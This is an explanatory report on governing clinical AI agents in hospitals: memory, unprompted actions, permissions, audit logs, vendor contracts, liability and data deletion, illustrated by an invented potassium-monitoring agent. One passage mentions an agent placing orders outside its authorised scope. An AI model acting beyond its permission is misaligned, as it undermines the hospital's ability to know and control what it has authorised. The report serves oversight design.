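# Control over memory, autonomous action and traceability in clinical AI

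## Memory, unprompted action and traceability in a clinical AI system

A clinical AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a clinical or administrative goal over several steps and uses tools such as the patient record. Most of the AI that hospitals have bought so far produces one output, a number or a piece of text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can look up a laboratory result, compare it with last year's, draft a letter to the patient and put a test order in front of a doctor before anyone has opened the chart. A hospital that installs an agent therefore has to make decisions that simpler tools did not require: what the software may keep from one task to the next, when it may start work without a request, and what record it must leave.

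### How an agent differs from a risk score or a chatbot

A sepsis score takes a patient's vital signs and laboratory values and returns the probability of a dangerous reaction to infection. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, class such tools as reactive. An X-ray model predicts a diagnosis or a language model summarises the notes, and someone else has to take the next step. By contrast, an agent given the goal of managing a patient's blood-thinning treatment, in their example, retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and proposes a monitoring schedule.

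The definition of an AI agent is loose. To select papers, *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified systems by how they were built as a whole, regardless of how capable their models were. A system counted as an agent if it had any one of four features: it runs in a loop in which one result affects the next step, calls on outside tools or databases, retains information across steps, or divides the job among several modules. A language model that merely answers a medical question has none of these. Because one feature was enough, a program that has a long memory but cannot act qualifies, as does one that acts but retains nothing. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) also uses the term broadly, and its catalogue of 29 agents includes an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.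 A hospital therefore learns little from the word "agent" in a sales brochure and has to ask which of the four features the product has.

Medical software that works without a clinician at each step predates AI agents. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, cite an autonomous system that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in primary care by following one fixed path to one predefined diagnosis. Hospital computers have also long issued alerts when a value crosses a preset threshold. According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, older automation runs fixed logic on structured inputs, such as a number in a field, whereas agents use language models to work through free text and situations that no rule covers. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat prediction, text generation and goal-directed action as capabilities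 that coexist rather than replace one another. A single agent may well use a risk score to select patients and a language model to write to them.

### Planning, action, reflection and memory

Dinc and Ardic describe medical agents by four functions that recur in the technical literature. Planning breaks a goal into steps and puts them in order. Action carries out those steps through other software. The agent retrieves a guideline, performs a calculation, or queries the electronic health record (EHR), which is the hospital's digital patient record and the software that runs it. The agent usually connects to other software through an application programming interface, a set of rules by which one program requests data or work from another.

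Reflection means checking results. Within one patient's case, this can include flagging a missing value or conflicting findings. Across many cases, it can include counting how often doctors override the agent and, over a longer period, watching for performance that declines or is worse in one group of patients. Dinc and Ardic want these checks to support human review. They are wary of agents that rewrite their own behaviour as they run, because nobody can then reproduce what the system did earlier.

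In their account, memory includes the context of the current encounter, previous decisions, outcomes and patient history. Fan and colleagues add earlier tool calls and human feedback. In a narrower sense, memory is any information the system keeps after a task and can use in a later one. This kind matters most to a hospital that wants to control the system. Working notes that the system discards when the task ends raise fewer problems.

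Dinc and Ardic's hypothetical monitoring example shows the four functions together. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect doctors follow with a clotting test. The agent compares each new test value with the target range, looks at the trend, and searches for an explanation, such as a missed dose or a new drug. It sends an immediate alert for a critical value and refers a borderline one to scheduled review. It keeps earlier values, so it can also detect a run of low readings that may mean the patient is skipping tablets. It may not change the dose without a person's consent. Dinc and Ardic's four-part scheme is useful as a vocabulary, but they acknowledge that no controlled trial has tested it against conventional decision support.

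### One potassium result, start to finish

The following example uses an invented hospital and illustrative details to explain the vocabulary. The hospital's follow-up agent monitors for abnormal potassium results, drafts messages and repeat-test orders, and takes 400 actions a day. Too much or too little potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm. But a high reading can also be false, because red cells that burst in the sample tube leak potassium into it, so the reading alone isn't enough to decide what to do.

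At 14:10 on a Tuesday, the laboratory files a result of 5.8 millimoles per litre for a 67-year-old outpatient, above its upper limit of 5.0. Filing the result triggers an unprompted action, which is one the system starts without anyone asking for it at that moment. A trigger is the event or time that starts such an action. Someone at the hospital has had to choose which values act as triggers, for which patients and at what hours.

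The agent reads the patient's record and finds a potassium of 4.6 in the spring, slightly reduced kidney function, and a three-week-old prescription for spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium. It also searches its own memory and finds a note from last year that the patient does not open portal messages but answers the telephone. The note is useful, though it may be out of date, and it exists only because someone allowed the system to keep this kind of information.

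The agent then drafts a telephone script asking the patient to come in the following morning and an order for a repeat test. Both drafts wait in a queue because the agent has permission to write them but not to send them. A permission is the stated set of actions the agent may take, for whom and under what conditions. The duty doctor reads the drafts, notices the new drug, changes "tomorrow morning" to "today" and signs. Her signature is an approval, meaning a named person's agreement to one proposed action before it takes effect. The order is a reversible action until the blood is drawn, since anyone can cancel it before it affects the patient, but the telephone call can't be reversed once the patient has heard it. A hospital could give the agent more or less independence than this, and it has to decide what the agent may do unasked at each step where the agent could act on its own.

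The repeat result is 4.8, and the laboratory reports that the first sample was damaged. The agent closes the task and stores a note that the high reading came from the damaged sample and that the telephone worked. The agent's designers have decided what it carries into the next case.

Throughout this process, the system keeps an audit log and decision records. An audit log is the time-ordered list of accesses and actions that a system writes automatically: chart opened at 14:10, order drafted at 14:11, order approved at 14:26. A decision record covers one action and includes the information used, the rule applied, the approval given and the result. The log shows that the agent opened the drug list, but only the decision record shows whether the spironolactone influenced the draft. Together they give the hospital traceability, the ability to reconstruct what the system did, on what information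 and under whose authority.

### Why the three controls cannot be set separately

Suppose the same patient's potassium reaches 6.1 three months later, and this time the sample is sound. The agent retrieves its note about the damaged sample, which was accurate for that sample, and wrongly applies it to the new result. It drafts a routine repeat for the following week, whereas in August it had proposed one for the next morning. The trigger worked and the agent stayed within its permission. The doctor, who has sixty other drafts to get through, sees a plausible, unalarming proposal and signs it.

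Xu, Ko and Kvedar warn that a standalone model may produce a single flawed output, while an agent can pass an error through a chain of dependent steps before a person intervenes. Memory lets that chain continue for months. A hospital therefore cannot judge a permission by its wording alone. For example, "May draft repeat-test orders" has a different meaning for a system with a year of notes about the patient than for one that starts fresh each time.

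If the hospital kept only an audit log, an investigator reviewing the delayed test would find that the agent opened the chart, drafted an order and obtained an approval. She would not find the note or learn that the agent used it, so the delay would look like the doctor's lapse. Dinc and Ardic want the audit trail to also record the guidelines consulted, how patient-specific factors influenced the recommendation, the alternatives the agent rejected and when human review began. They also want the documentation to separate what the agent initiated from what a clinician approved. In this case, a list of the memory entries the agent retrieved would be as useful as any of those records.

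At 400 actions a day, the hospital accumulates 146,000 decision records a year, each containing a name, a test result, perhaps a drug and a reason. These records are patient data, so they need their own rules on who may read them and when they are deleted. If the agent can search them while working on a new case, they are also part of its memory, even if the product's manual calls them something else. A hospital that deletes "memory" after 90 days but lets the agent search seven years of records has not limited the agent's memory to 90 days. It can let investigators read the records but block the agent's access, though somebody has to make that decision and then test that the block works.

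A clinical AI system needs these controls even when its predictions are good. Dinc and Ardic count it as a task failure if an agent reaches the correct diagnosis but does not tell the responsible clinician. They also treat an order outside the agent's authorised scope as a violation, even if the test was clinically appropriate. The second judgement is more open to dispute, because the patient may have benefited. But if a hospital excuses such orders whenever the outcome is good, it no longer knows what it has authorised the agent to do.

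### Who can change what

Six parties have some hold on a system like the potassium agent, and their technical reach differs a good deal from their formal responsibility.

The hospital sets the agent's cut-off values, picks the clinics, chooses whose queue receives the drafts and can switch the agent off. Increasingly, it can also build the agent. Epic, the largest vendor of EHR software in the United States, previewed Agent Factory in March 2026 and has since begun rolling it out. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* describes it as a platform for building, running and monitoring agents. According to TechTarget, hospitals can load these agents with their own policies and knowledge bases. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on the safety of software that health staff make with AI tools, stresses that any staff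 member can configure an agent in Agent Factory without writing code. This lets more people change what triggers an agent, and a hospital may end up with more agents than people who understand them.

The EHR vendor decides what hospitals can configure. It builds the interfaces through which an agent reads and writes, so it determines whether the agent can place an order or only propose one, whether a memory entry has a delete button, and which events reach the audit log. It can also add options in a new release. *The VIBE-HI framework* records that Oracle Health added autonomous order creation to its clinical agent in February 2026. Hospitals often have no second supplier in place for this kind of work. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of US hospitals that use AI to write portal messages get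 the tool solely from their EHR developer.

A separate developer often trains the language model that the vendor uses, and can replace one version with another. The developer does not set or change the potassium cut-off, but a new version of the model may phrase messages differently or give more weight to an old note, even when no setting at the hospital has changed.

The clinician can edit, approve or reject a draft and can correct the chart. She can correct the agent's memory only if the vendor has built a screen for it. The patient has even less technical control. He can change his contact preferences or tell the clinic that he now reads his portal messages, but he cannot ensure that the correction reaches the data the agent uses.

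Regulators can set or drop conditions for selling or certifying clinical AI software, but they do not change the running software themselves. In December 2025, US health officials proposed removing the requirement for an AI model card from one certification criterion. A model card summarizes how a model was developed and how it performs. If the rule takes effect, hospitals that want this information may have to negotiate for it in their contracts.

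A single instruction can require action from several of these parties. If the hospital wants notes about damaged samples to expire after 90 days, it can write the policy on its own, but the vendor has to supply a way to delete the notes. If the model developer keeps copies of the text it processes, those copies need an expiry date too.

### How many hospitals use such systems

AI drafting tools are now common in US hospitals. In a survey of 2,203 hospitals, fielded from April to October 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 73% used ambient scribes and 42% used AI to write portal messages. Both tools normally produce text for a clinician to review. The questionnaire listed sixteen uses of AI but did not include agents that take actions.

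Adoption figures for AI agents are small and less certain. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* reports January 2026 research in which 43% of senior executives at US provider organisations were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. Microsoft sells this kind of software and has no obvious reason to understate its spread. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* found that a much higher share, 19%, had implemented agents, but its respondents include insurers and healthcare technology firms, and the technology firms are ahead in adoption. For hospitals, the lower figure is probably more accurate, at least as of the start of 2026; Agent Factory came later and may already have changed it. KLAS Research's *Healthcare AI Update 2025*, which draws on interviews with healthcare leaders, also found that explicit mentions of agents were a small fraction of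 the thousands of uses reported. The most common of these were patient interactions such as booking appointments, which is very different from acting on a potassium result.

A few live systems come closer. At The Christ Hospital in Ohio, Epic's software reviewed routine chest X-ray reports for incidental findings, a task much like watching for stray potassium values. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* reports Epic's claim that this contributed to the earlier detection of more than 100 lung cancers. The count comes from the vendor and cannot show how many of those cancers doctors would have caught in time anyway. Independent evaluation is scarce across the field. Of the 29 agents in the catalogue by Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 20 have no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine have been evaluated only through early observation, simulation or bench testing.

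## Deciding who has authority over the system

Because the products on sale have had so little independent evaluation, a hospital that installs the potassium agent depends heavily on its own staff to notice and correct problems. Before switching the agent on, the hospital has to name who may change the memory settings, the permission and the records, and who is responsible if a patient is harmed. The person who decides on a change is often not the person whose login makes it. A kidney specialist may decide to raise the cut-off from 5.1 to 5.5, but an analyst in the IT department enters it. If the analyst's account can also change the cut-off without the specialist's approval, she doesn't really control it.

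### The AMA's four questions

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, released a framework for agentic AI on 13 October 2026. Kallur's summary in the *National Law Review* quotes its central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework is not binding, but according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the AMA intends to use the same questions in its work on liability, licensing and regulation, so hospitals may later face them in a more binding form.

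The AMA asks what clinical function the AI performs, and wants the answer to cover the task, the intended use, the patients and the clinical setting. "Follows up abnormal potassium results" would be too vague, because the AMA lists both monitoring and triage as functions, and the agent also does triage when it proposes a repeat test for tomorrow instead of next week. A more precise answer would be that the agent monitors results for adult outpatients, proposes a date for a repeat test and drafts the message. It would exclude inpatients, and also anyone on dialysis, because potassium rises between dialysis sessions and has to be interpreted differently. If someone later connects the emergency department's results to the agent, the written answer makes it clear that this is a new function and needs a new decision.

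The question on evidence and risk covers both what shows that the AI can do the job and what happens if it fails. Hospitals should look at performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and fit with their own patients, and look more closely where a failure would do more damage. A false alarm from the potassium agent means an unnecessary trip and blood test for the patient, while a repeat test that comes a week late could be fatal. If one action in a hundred were wrong (an illustrative rate), the agent would make four mistakes a day, and the hospital would need to know how many of them were delays. If the vendor tested the agent only where few samples arrive damaged, a hospital that receives many damaged samples would also need evidence that the agent works there.

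Authority covers what the AI may do, under what conditions, and with what human or institutional oversight. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), in discussing agents that Oracle is developing to handle referrals, distinguishes between reading a document, suggesting where it should go, placing it in a queue and updating a record. The hospital can draw the same kind of distinctions in the potassium agent's written permission. The agent may read results, drug lists and notes, draft messages and orders, and put the drafts in the duty doctor's queue. It may not send a message, place an order or write to the chart. The same document should list the kinds of notes the agent may store. The duty doctor approves each draft, but somebody else has to review the drafts in bulk, since no doctor on a single shift will see a pattern across 400 actions a day.

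The AMA recommends that providers revisit evidence and authority frequently. If an agent's drafts get worse, it should lose permissions, and a hospital needs someone authorized to revoke them.

The AMA directs providers to judge accountability by considering each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or limit harm. Three parties may meet these criteria in the error where the agent applied an old note about a damaged sample to a sound reading of 6.1 and proposed a repeat a week later. The hospital had authority over how long it kept such notes, and the vendor controlled whether the approval screen displayed the note. Either may have known of similar errors at other sites. The duty doctor had the reading on her screen and could have prevented the delay, but the sixty other drafts waiting made that difficult. All three bear some responsibility, but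 the AMA's criteria do not determine how much each bears. Because the framework consists of questions, it also leaves each hospital to decide how much evidence it needs before letting an agent send a message without approval.

### One committee or several

Someone has to answer these questions and be able to refuse. The simplest arrangement is a single committee for the whole hospital. It can see every agent, including two that write to the same patient, and it can bring together expertise that a kidney clinic lacks. At Surescripts, which runs a US network for electronic prescriptions, Josephson found that legal, privacy, product, IT, medical informatics, software and security staff shared governance, and few specialties could supply that range of expertise themselves.

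Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become "a choke point" for new AI tools. Emory encourages its clinical specialties and functional areas to develop their own governance, on the grounds that they know what they need. Cases still need further oversight if they involve patient-facing autonomy, agentic behaviour, conflicts of interest or unauthorised use of AI, which Emory calls escalation triggers.

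The potassium agent shows agentic behaviour from its first day, and it would gain patient-facing autonomy if the hospital let it send messages itself. Under Emory's rules, it would therefore need central review. So would most agents, which means the model devolves less authority over agents than it appears to. A specialty could presumably approve a tool that only summarises notes, but not one that works through a laboratory queue unasked. That division seems right, and it leaves the central reviewers with fewer tools to review. The question of who approves agents already matters at Emory, which runs agents that remind patients to fill prescriptions after discharge.

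A hospital that copies the list should add a change to an agent already in use as another condition, because a longer memory, a new group of patients or a new model version can make it a different agent from the one a committee approved.

*To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) sets out the AMA's advice, which has three tiers. Executives set priorities and delegate, advisory councils review the technology, and front-line specialists help develop and deploy it. A hospital that adopts the three tiers still has to decide which of them can say no. For the potassium agent, the committee could control the permission and memory settings, because mistakes there affect privacy and other departments. The kidney specialists could set the cut-offs within a range the committee has agreed, since they know which patients live comfortably with a potassium level of 5.4 and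 shouldn't have to wait a month for a meeting to act on it.

Neither level can review everything. In April, the AMA (2026) received a resolution proposing regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. For the potassium agent alone, a weekly meeting would have to consider 2,800 actions, so whoever holds the authority will have to work from samples and counts.

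### The vendor's controls and the hospital's own

When a committee forbids an action, software has to block it. The hospital can rely on the EHR's controls, build its own, or combine them.

Controls inside the EHR work regardless of what the language model produces. If the agent's account has no right to place orders, the record system rejects any order it submits. The vendor maintains the controls, and the hospital's analysts already know the screens. A small hospital may have no realistic alternative. The vendor also builds the page on which the doctor approves drafts, so it largely determines whether her approval is a meaningful check. Josephson would check whether a reviewer can see the source information and the uncertainty, and whether she can correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow. A hospital can rarely add these features to a vendor's page itself.

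The drawback is that the hospital depends on the vendor. A vendor that also sells the agent supplies the evidence of how its own product behaved. When a new release adds autonomous ordering, as Oracle Health's did, the hospital also has to find out whether the feature ships switched on or off.

The hospital's own controls might include a gateway that checks the agent's requests, a copy of the logs on the hospital's servers, and a login for the agent that the hospital's security team can disable. These controls can cover agents from several suppliers and stay in place when one is replaced. They also need engineers, including someone on call at night, and a vendor's update can break them without warning. A gateway can't check an agent that runs entirely inside the EHR, because the agent's requests never pass through it.

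For the potassium agent, a reasonable split is for the EHR to enforce the permission and the hospital to keep its own copy of the logs and its own way to disable the agent's login. The hospital can add the gateway later. Without its own copy of the logs, the hospital would have to ask the vendor for evidence about the vendor's own product, possibly during a dispute.

### Five contract terms

Much of this depends on what the vendor has agreed to in writing, because a hospital with a good policy on memory may still have no contractual right to carry it out.

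Access to the logs comes first because the other terms are hard to enforce without it. The hospital needs the full audit log and decision records, including the memory entries the agent retrieved, within a fixed time and in a form its staff can search. If the terms promise only "reasonable access on request", the hospital could receive the records as a PDF three weeks after an incident.

The second term is notice of model changes. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA resolved to press for audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, including audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. That policy is aimed mainly at insurers' coverage decisions, but the same reasoning applies here, and a hospital can't audit a change it hasn't heard about. For the potassium agent, the contract might give the hospital 30 days' notice (an illustrative figure), a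 chance to test the new version on past results, and the right to keep the old version until testing is finished.

A contract clause that lets the vendor use data "to improve its services" may cover training a model on patients' messages and doctors' corrections. When the duty doctor changes "tomorrow morning" to "today", for example, she creates a correction that a developer would want for training. A hospital may be happy to share this data, since patients elsewhere could benefit. But it should decide knowingly, because deleting the text later does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

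The contract should state the hospital's right to switch off the agent, because other terms can weaken that right. For example, the contract may set a minimum monthly fee or bundle the agent with something the hospital can't do without. The hospital should be able to stop the agent at once, without the vendor's consent and without losing the laboratory inbox. It also needs staff who can go back to reading the results themselves.

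Finally, the contract has to cover what happens when it ends. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already requires vendor contracts to provide for the return or destruction of patient data at termination, if feasible, but "if feasible" leaves room for argument. A better clause would set a date and cover copies that the model developer holds. It would also require the decision records to be returned in a readable form before anyone deletes them, because a patient may sue years after the hospital has changed supplier.

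### Who answers for harm

Contract wording can also decide who pays. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This was one case in one state, but it suggests that a vendor may later defend itself by relying on the duty doctor's signature, which the hospital requires as a safety measure.

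In late October 2026, the AMA put forward a liability framework for clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses from legal claims. Under such a clause, a hospital can have to pay even when it is not at fault. The AMA's announcement presents the framework as a call for clear accountability that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

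On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which makes its policy, went further. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would make the company that built, sold or distributed a defective clinical AI product liable for harm to patients, rather than the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA would protect physicians who used the tool as intended, and would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. These are lobbying positions and do not bind any legislature.

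The AMA's argument depends on what a physician can check. In one of its examples, a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. The damaged-sample note is such a case. If the approval screen never showed the note, it's hard to see why the doctor should be held responsible for the agent's use of it. But she could see a potassium of 6.1, and a lawyer for the vendor would ask whether she was using the tool "as intended" when she signed a draft that postponed the repeat test for a week.

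The same policy would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its advice. Without some protection, any rejected draft could be used against a doctor in a later lawsuit, and doctors will learn to sign drafts to avoid that risk. California places the duty on health facilities instead. KFF reports that state law requires them to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. A workable law protecting physicians would stop a court from treating the rejection itself as proof of fault, while leaving doctors answerable for the care they gave. Suppose the agent proposes a repeat test for the next morning, the doctor rejects the draft without reading the chart, and the patient collapses. The doctor should still be answerable for that lapse, because it would have been negligent even if the agent had never existed.

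Medical boards start from the physician's responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state bodies that license and discipline doctors, and human accountability was one of the central themes of its report on AI (FSMB, 2024). An analysis on JD Supra quotes the report as stating that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". It also notes that the FSMB would scrutinise clinical decision support more closely than administrative tasks. The FSMB's position conflicts less with the AMA's than it appears to, because the two partly concern different consequences: damages awarded by a court and restrictions a board can place on a licence. Even if every state adopted the AMA's policy, a doctor who signed sixty drafts unread could still have to explain herself to her board.

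The boards' view may shift. In early October the FSMB convened a workgroup on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician supervision. KFF expects draft recommendations, which will not be binding either, within weeks or months. On 12 November the AMA and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum. The announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, reposted by a user named cfelixcpa, lists shared priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce, but that list is not an agreement on who pays. The proceedings are apparently the report that the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI offers as *AI and the Practice of Medicine*.

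According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because many systems are opaque, which makes their flaws hard for hospitals to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Neither position addresses who should compensate the patient. The FDA cannot settle that question, since it oversees only software that counts as a medical device and, as DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points out, does not regulate the practice of medicine.

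The hospitals' argument has some force for the language model, which they cannot inspect, but much less for the cut-offs, memory settings and number of drafts in a doctor's queue, which they chose. If a hospital requires duty doctors to work from the agent's queue, the AMA would hold it responsible for harmful errors that result. Making the queue optional might reduce that exposure, but the hospital would then have two routes for abnormal results, which could get lost between them. The hospital would do better to require the queue, accept the responsibility in writing, and negotiate with the vendor over the rest.

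### Owners for the potassium agent

The table shows one possible division of authority, and a real hospital would name a person and a deputy for each role. The clinical lead is a kidney specialist, and the chief medical information officer is the physician in charge of clinical software. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA expects physicians to help define where human oversight remains essential and to intervene when the technology fails a patient. Any duty doctor can therefore stop the agent, but restarting it takes two people. The clinical lead cannot alter the records, because they are evidence about her own decisions.

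| Matter | Who decides | Who carries it out | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and patient groups | AI committee, on the clinical lead's proposal | Clinical lead | A new patient group needs a new decision |
| Triggers: cut-off values and hours | Clinical lead | EHR analyst | Only within the committee's agreed range |
| Permission | AI committee | EHR analyst | Clinical lead may narrow it alone but not widen it |
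| Approval of each draft | Duty doctor | Duty doctor | She may edit or reject any draft |
| Memory: kinds of notes and how long they last | AI committee, with the privacy officer | EHR analyst, or the vendor where no setting exists | No new kind of note without a fresh decision |
| Correction of a single wrong note | Treating clinician | Clinical lead's team | The decision record keeps the old wording |
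| Audit log and decision records | Patient safety officer | Records staff, using the hospital's own copy | Clinical lead and vendor may read but not alter them |
| New model version | Chief medical information officer | Vendor | Only after a test on old results |
| Switching off | Any duty doctor | Duty doctor, with the security team as backup | Restart needs the clinical lead and the chief medical information officer |
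| Contract terms | General counsel | Purchasing department | No signature until the committee has seen the five terms |
| Answering to a harmed patient | Chief medical officer | Patient safety officer investigates | Courts and medical boards decide legal and professional fault |

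## Deciding what the system may keep

The AI committee and the privacy officer control the potassium agent's memory, but they can't do so with a single retention period because text about a patient remains in several places. Different people can read each one, and in some of them nobody can delete an entry.

### Where information stays

While the agent handles a potassium result, its software puts the result, the drug list and any stored notes into the context window, which is the text the language model is working on. The window empties when the task ends, but some products keep a transcript of each task, called the session history, so that the agent can resume an interrupted job. The long-term patient store holds information the agent keeps between cases, such as the note that this patient answers the telephone.

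Clinical AI systems often keep clinicians' preferences in a separate store. A duty doctor may want kidney function at the top of every draft about a potassium result, and storing that preference is harmless. But if the agent also learns that she usually accepts a repeat test after a week, it may propose later tests for every patient on her shift, and no patient's file will show why.

An ambient scribe leaves an audio recording and a transcript. The vendor's logs hold copies of the text sent to the model, typically for tracing faults. If anyone trains a model on this material, traces of it also stay in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. The table shows what is typical for each of these places, but products differ, so a hospital has to check its own.

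| Place | Who can see it | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Staff, if the product displays it | Nobody needs to, since the next task rebuilds it | It empties with the task |
| Session history | Hospital analysts and vendor support | Usually nobody; a later entry can add a correction | The hospital, if the vendor supplies a setting |
| Long-term patient store | Clinicians, if the vendor has built a screen | The treating clinician, on the same screen | The hospital, with the vendor's help for copies |
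| Clinician preferences | The clinician and EHR analysts | The clinician | The clinician or an analyst |
| Recordings and transcripts | The vendor, and the clinician while she checks the note | The clinician corrects the note and leaves the audio alone | The vendor, on a schedule the hospital should set |
| Vendor's logs | The vendor, and sometimes the model developer | Usually nobody | The vendor, if the contract requires it |
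| Model weights | Nobody can look up a single fact | The developer, imprecisely, by further training | The developer, with certainty only by retraining without the data |

Deleting an entry often removes only one copy of it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that retain information between tasks, describes entries that are deleted from the store while their content survives elsewhere. The content can remain in an earlier summary, a cached prompt, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lets software find text with a similar meaning. Other systems rank older memories lower in a search instead of deleting them. A query that closely matches an old memory still retrieves it, so this does not satisfy a patient who has asked for deletion. ChatGPT users also have to delete saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps separately,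 according to the survey's reading of OpenAI's documentation.

Weights are the hardest place to delete from because training spreads each fact over many numbers that also carry other facts. A developer can't isolate and delete a fact about one patient's potassium, and trying to suppress it may damage something else. Researchers have developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, but the survey cites work in which a rephrased question recovered a concept the model had supposedly unlearned. It also cites work showing that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass the check meant to confirm its removal. Some developers put new learning into a small add-on set of weights that they can discard whole, but this removes everyone else's data along with the patient's. The hospital's main protection is therefore the contract term on training.

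Research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on auditing or deleting it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 88 dealt with auditing how a system had used it, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with undoing decisions that rested on a bad entry. The survey doesn't cover every paper, but most of its search rounds targeted these neglected subjects, so the search method is unlikely to explain the imbalance. In health care, they found no clinical system that tied its memory to the audit and deletion duties in privacy law, and no clinical benchmark that checked whether a deletion had reached every copy. Commercial products may do better than the published research, but a buyer should still ask the vendor to delete a test patient and then search for that patient in every place the table lists.

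### A rewritten summary or a governed record

The main design choice is how to store long-term information about patients. In the simpler design, the language model keeps a paragraph about each patient and rewrites it after every case. This takes few resources, can accommodate anything a patient might mention, and gives the doctor readable text.

Shortening a note can turn a fact about one blood sample into a claim about the patient. In the case of the damaged potassium sample, the agent might write in August, "Potassium 5.8, laboratory reported damaged sample, repeat 4.8." After two more cases the model shortens the paragraph, and the sentence becomes "tends to have falsely high potassium readings." No laboratory or doctor said that, and the date and source are gone. When an accurate reading of 6.1 arrives in November, the new sentence supports the same delay that harmed the patient.

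The alternative is a governed patient state, in which each fact is a separate entry with a source, a date and a rule for changing it. The August entry would record that the sample was damaged, that this applies only to the 5.8 result, and that the source is the laboratory's comment on that tube. Only the laboratory could change it. The agent could use it to explain the August result but not to lower the urgency of a later result.

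Pissarra and Souza argue for this design in *Generated Context versus Governed State* (August 2026). They use "generated context" to mean a picture of the patient that software assembles in the context window for each question and then discards. They accept that language models are useful for reading documents and drafting entries, but object that generated context leaves the hospital with no picture of the patient outside the model that it can inspect, correct or compare with last month's.

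At a minimum, they require one lasting record per patient, defined meanings and units, a source for every element, rules on who may assert or correct a fact, and a way to look up what the system had on record at an earlier date. If the state feeds clinical decisions, they also require the system to represent uncertainty explicitly, check entries against fixed rules, and carry each correction through to whatever depended on the old value. The potassium agent would have to meet this stricter standard because it proposes when a patient should have a repeat test.

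Each entry needs more than one date. Pissarra and Souza keep four: when something happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it, and when the system's picture of the patient first reflected it. Suppose a hospital treats a patient in January and sends the discharge summary in February. An investigator reviewing a decision from late January needs to know that the agent could not have had the summary, even though the dates inside it are from January.

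They also want the system to distinguish between kinds of missing information. "No allergies documented" may mean that nobody asked, while "patient reports no allergies" is an answer. Likewise, if the agent finds no potassium result since the spring, the patient may not have been tested, or may have been tested at another hospital whose records the system can't see. Those two cases need different messages.

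The paper's longest example is a patient whose creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was 1.1 in January 2022, after an acute kidney injury the year before. Another institution tested him in 2023, but the results never arrived. In 2024 a doctor asks whether he can safely have contrast dye injected for a scan. In the example, a system that searches documents finds the 1.1 and answers that the scan can go ahead. The governed system answers that his current kidney function is unknown, gives the old value with its date, and suggests a quick test.

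Pissarra and Souza constructed this case and did not run either system on it. They acknowledge that their paper makes an argument without an experiment, and that their definition of accountability already contains most of what they derive from it. Both work for MyndwareMed, which builds this kind of infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. A good language model given a creatinine result from 2022 may well point out its age without any governed state. But nothing in the simpler design guarantees this, and nobody could check afterwards what the system had treated as true.

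A little evidence from outside medicine supports the source field. According to Ding and colleagues, Kwon (2026) found that a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source was worse than an empty memory, and that requiring the system to write the source first fixed the problem. This finding does not show that a hospital needs the whole architecture.

*PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that already uses part of this design. PIA stores memories for a consumer health assistant that talks mainly in Korean. It sorts what users say into typed records, such as a prescription, a dose taken or a test result. Each record includes a quotation from the user, the date of the event and the date the user mentioned it. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, convert phrases like "three days ago" into dates. If someone asks about a test that is not in the store,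 PIA returns nothing instead of the closest match.

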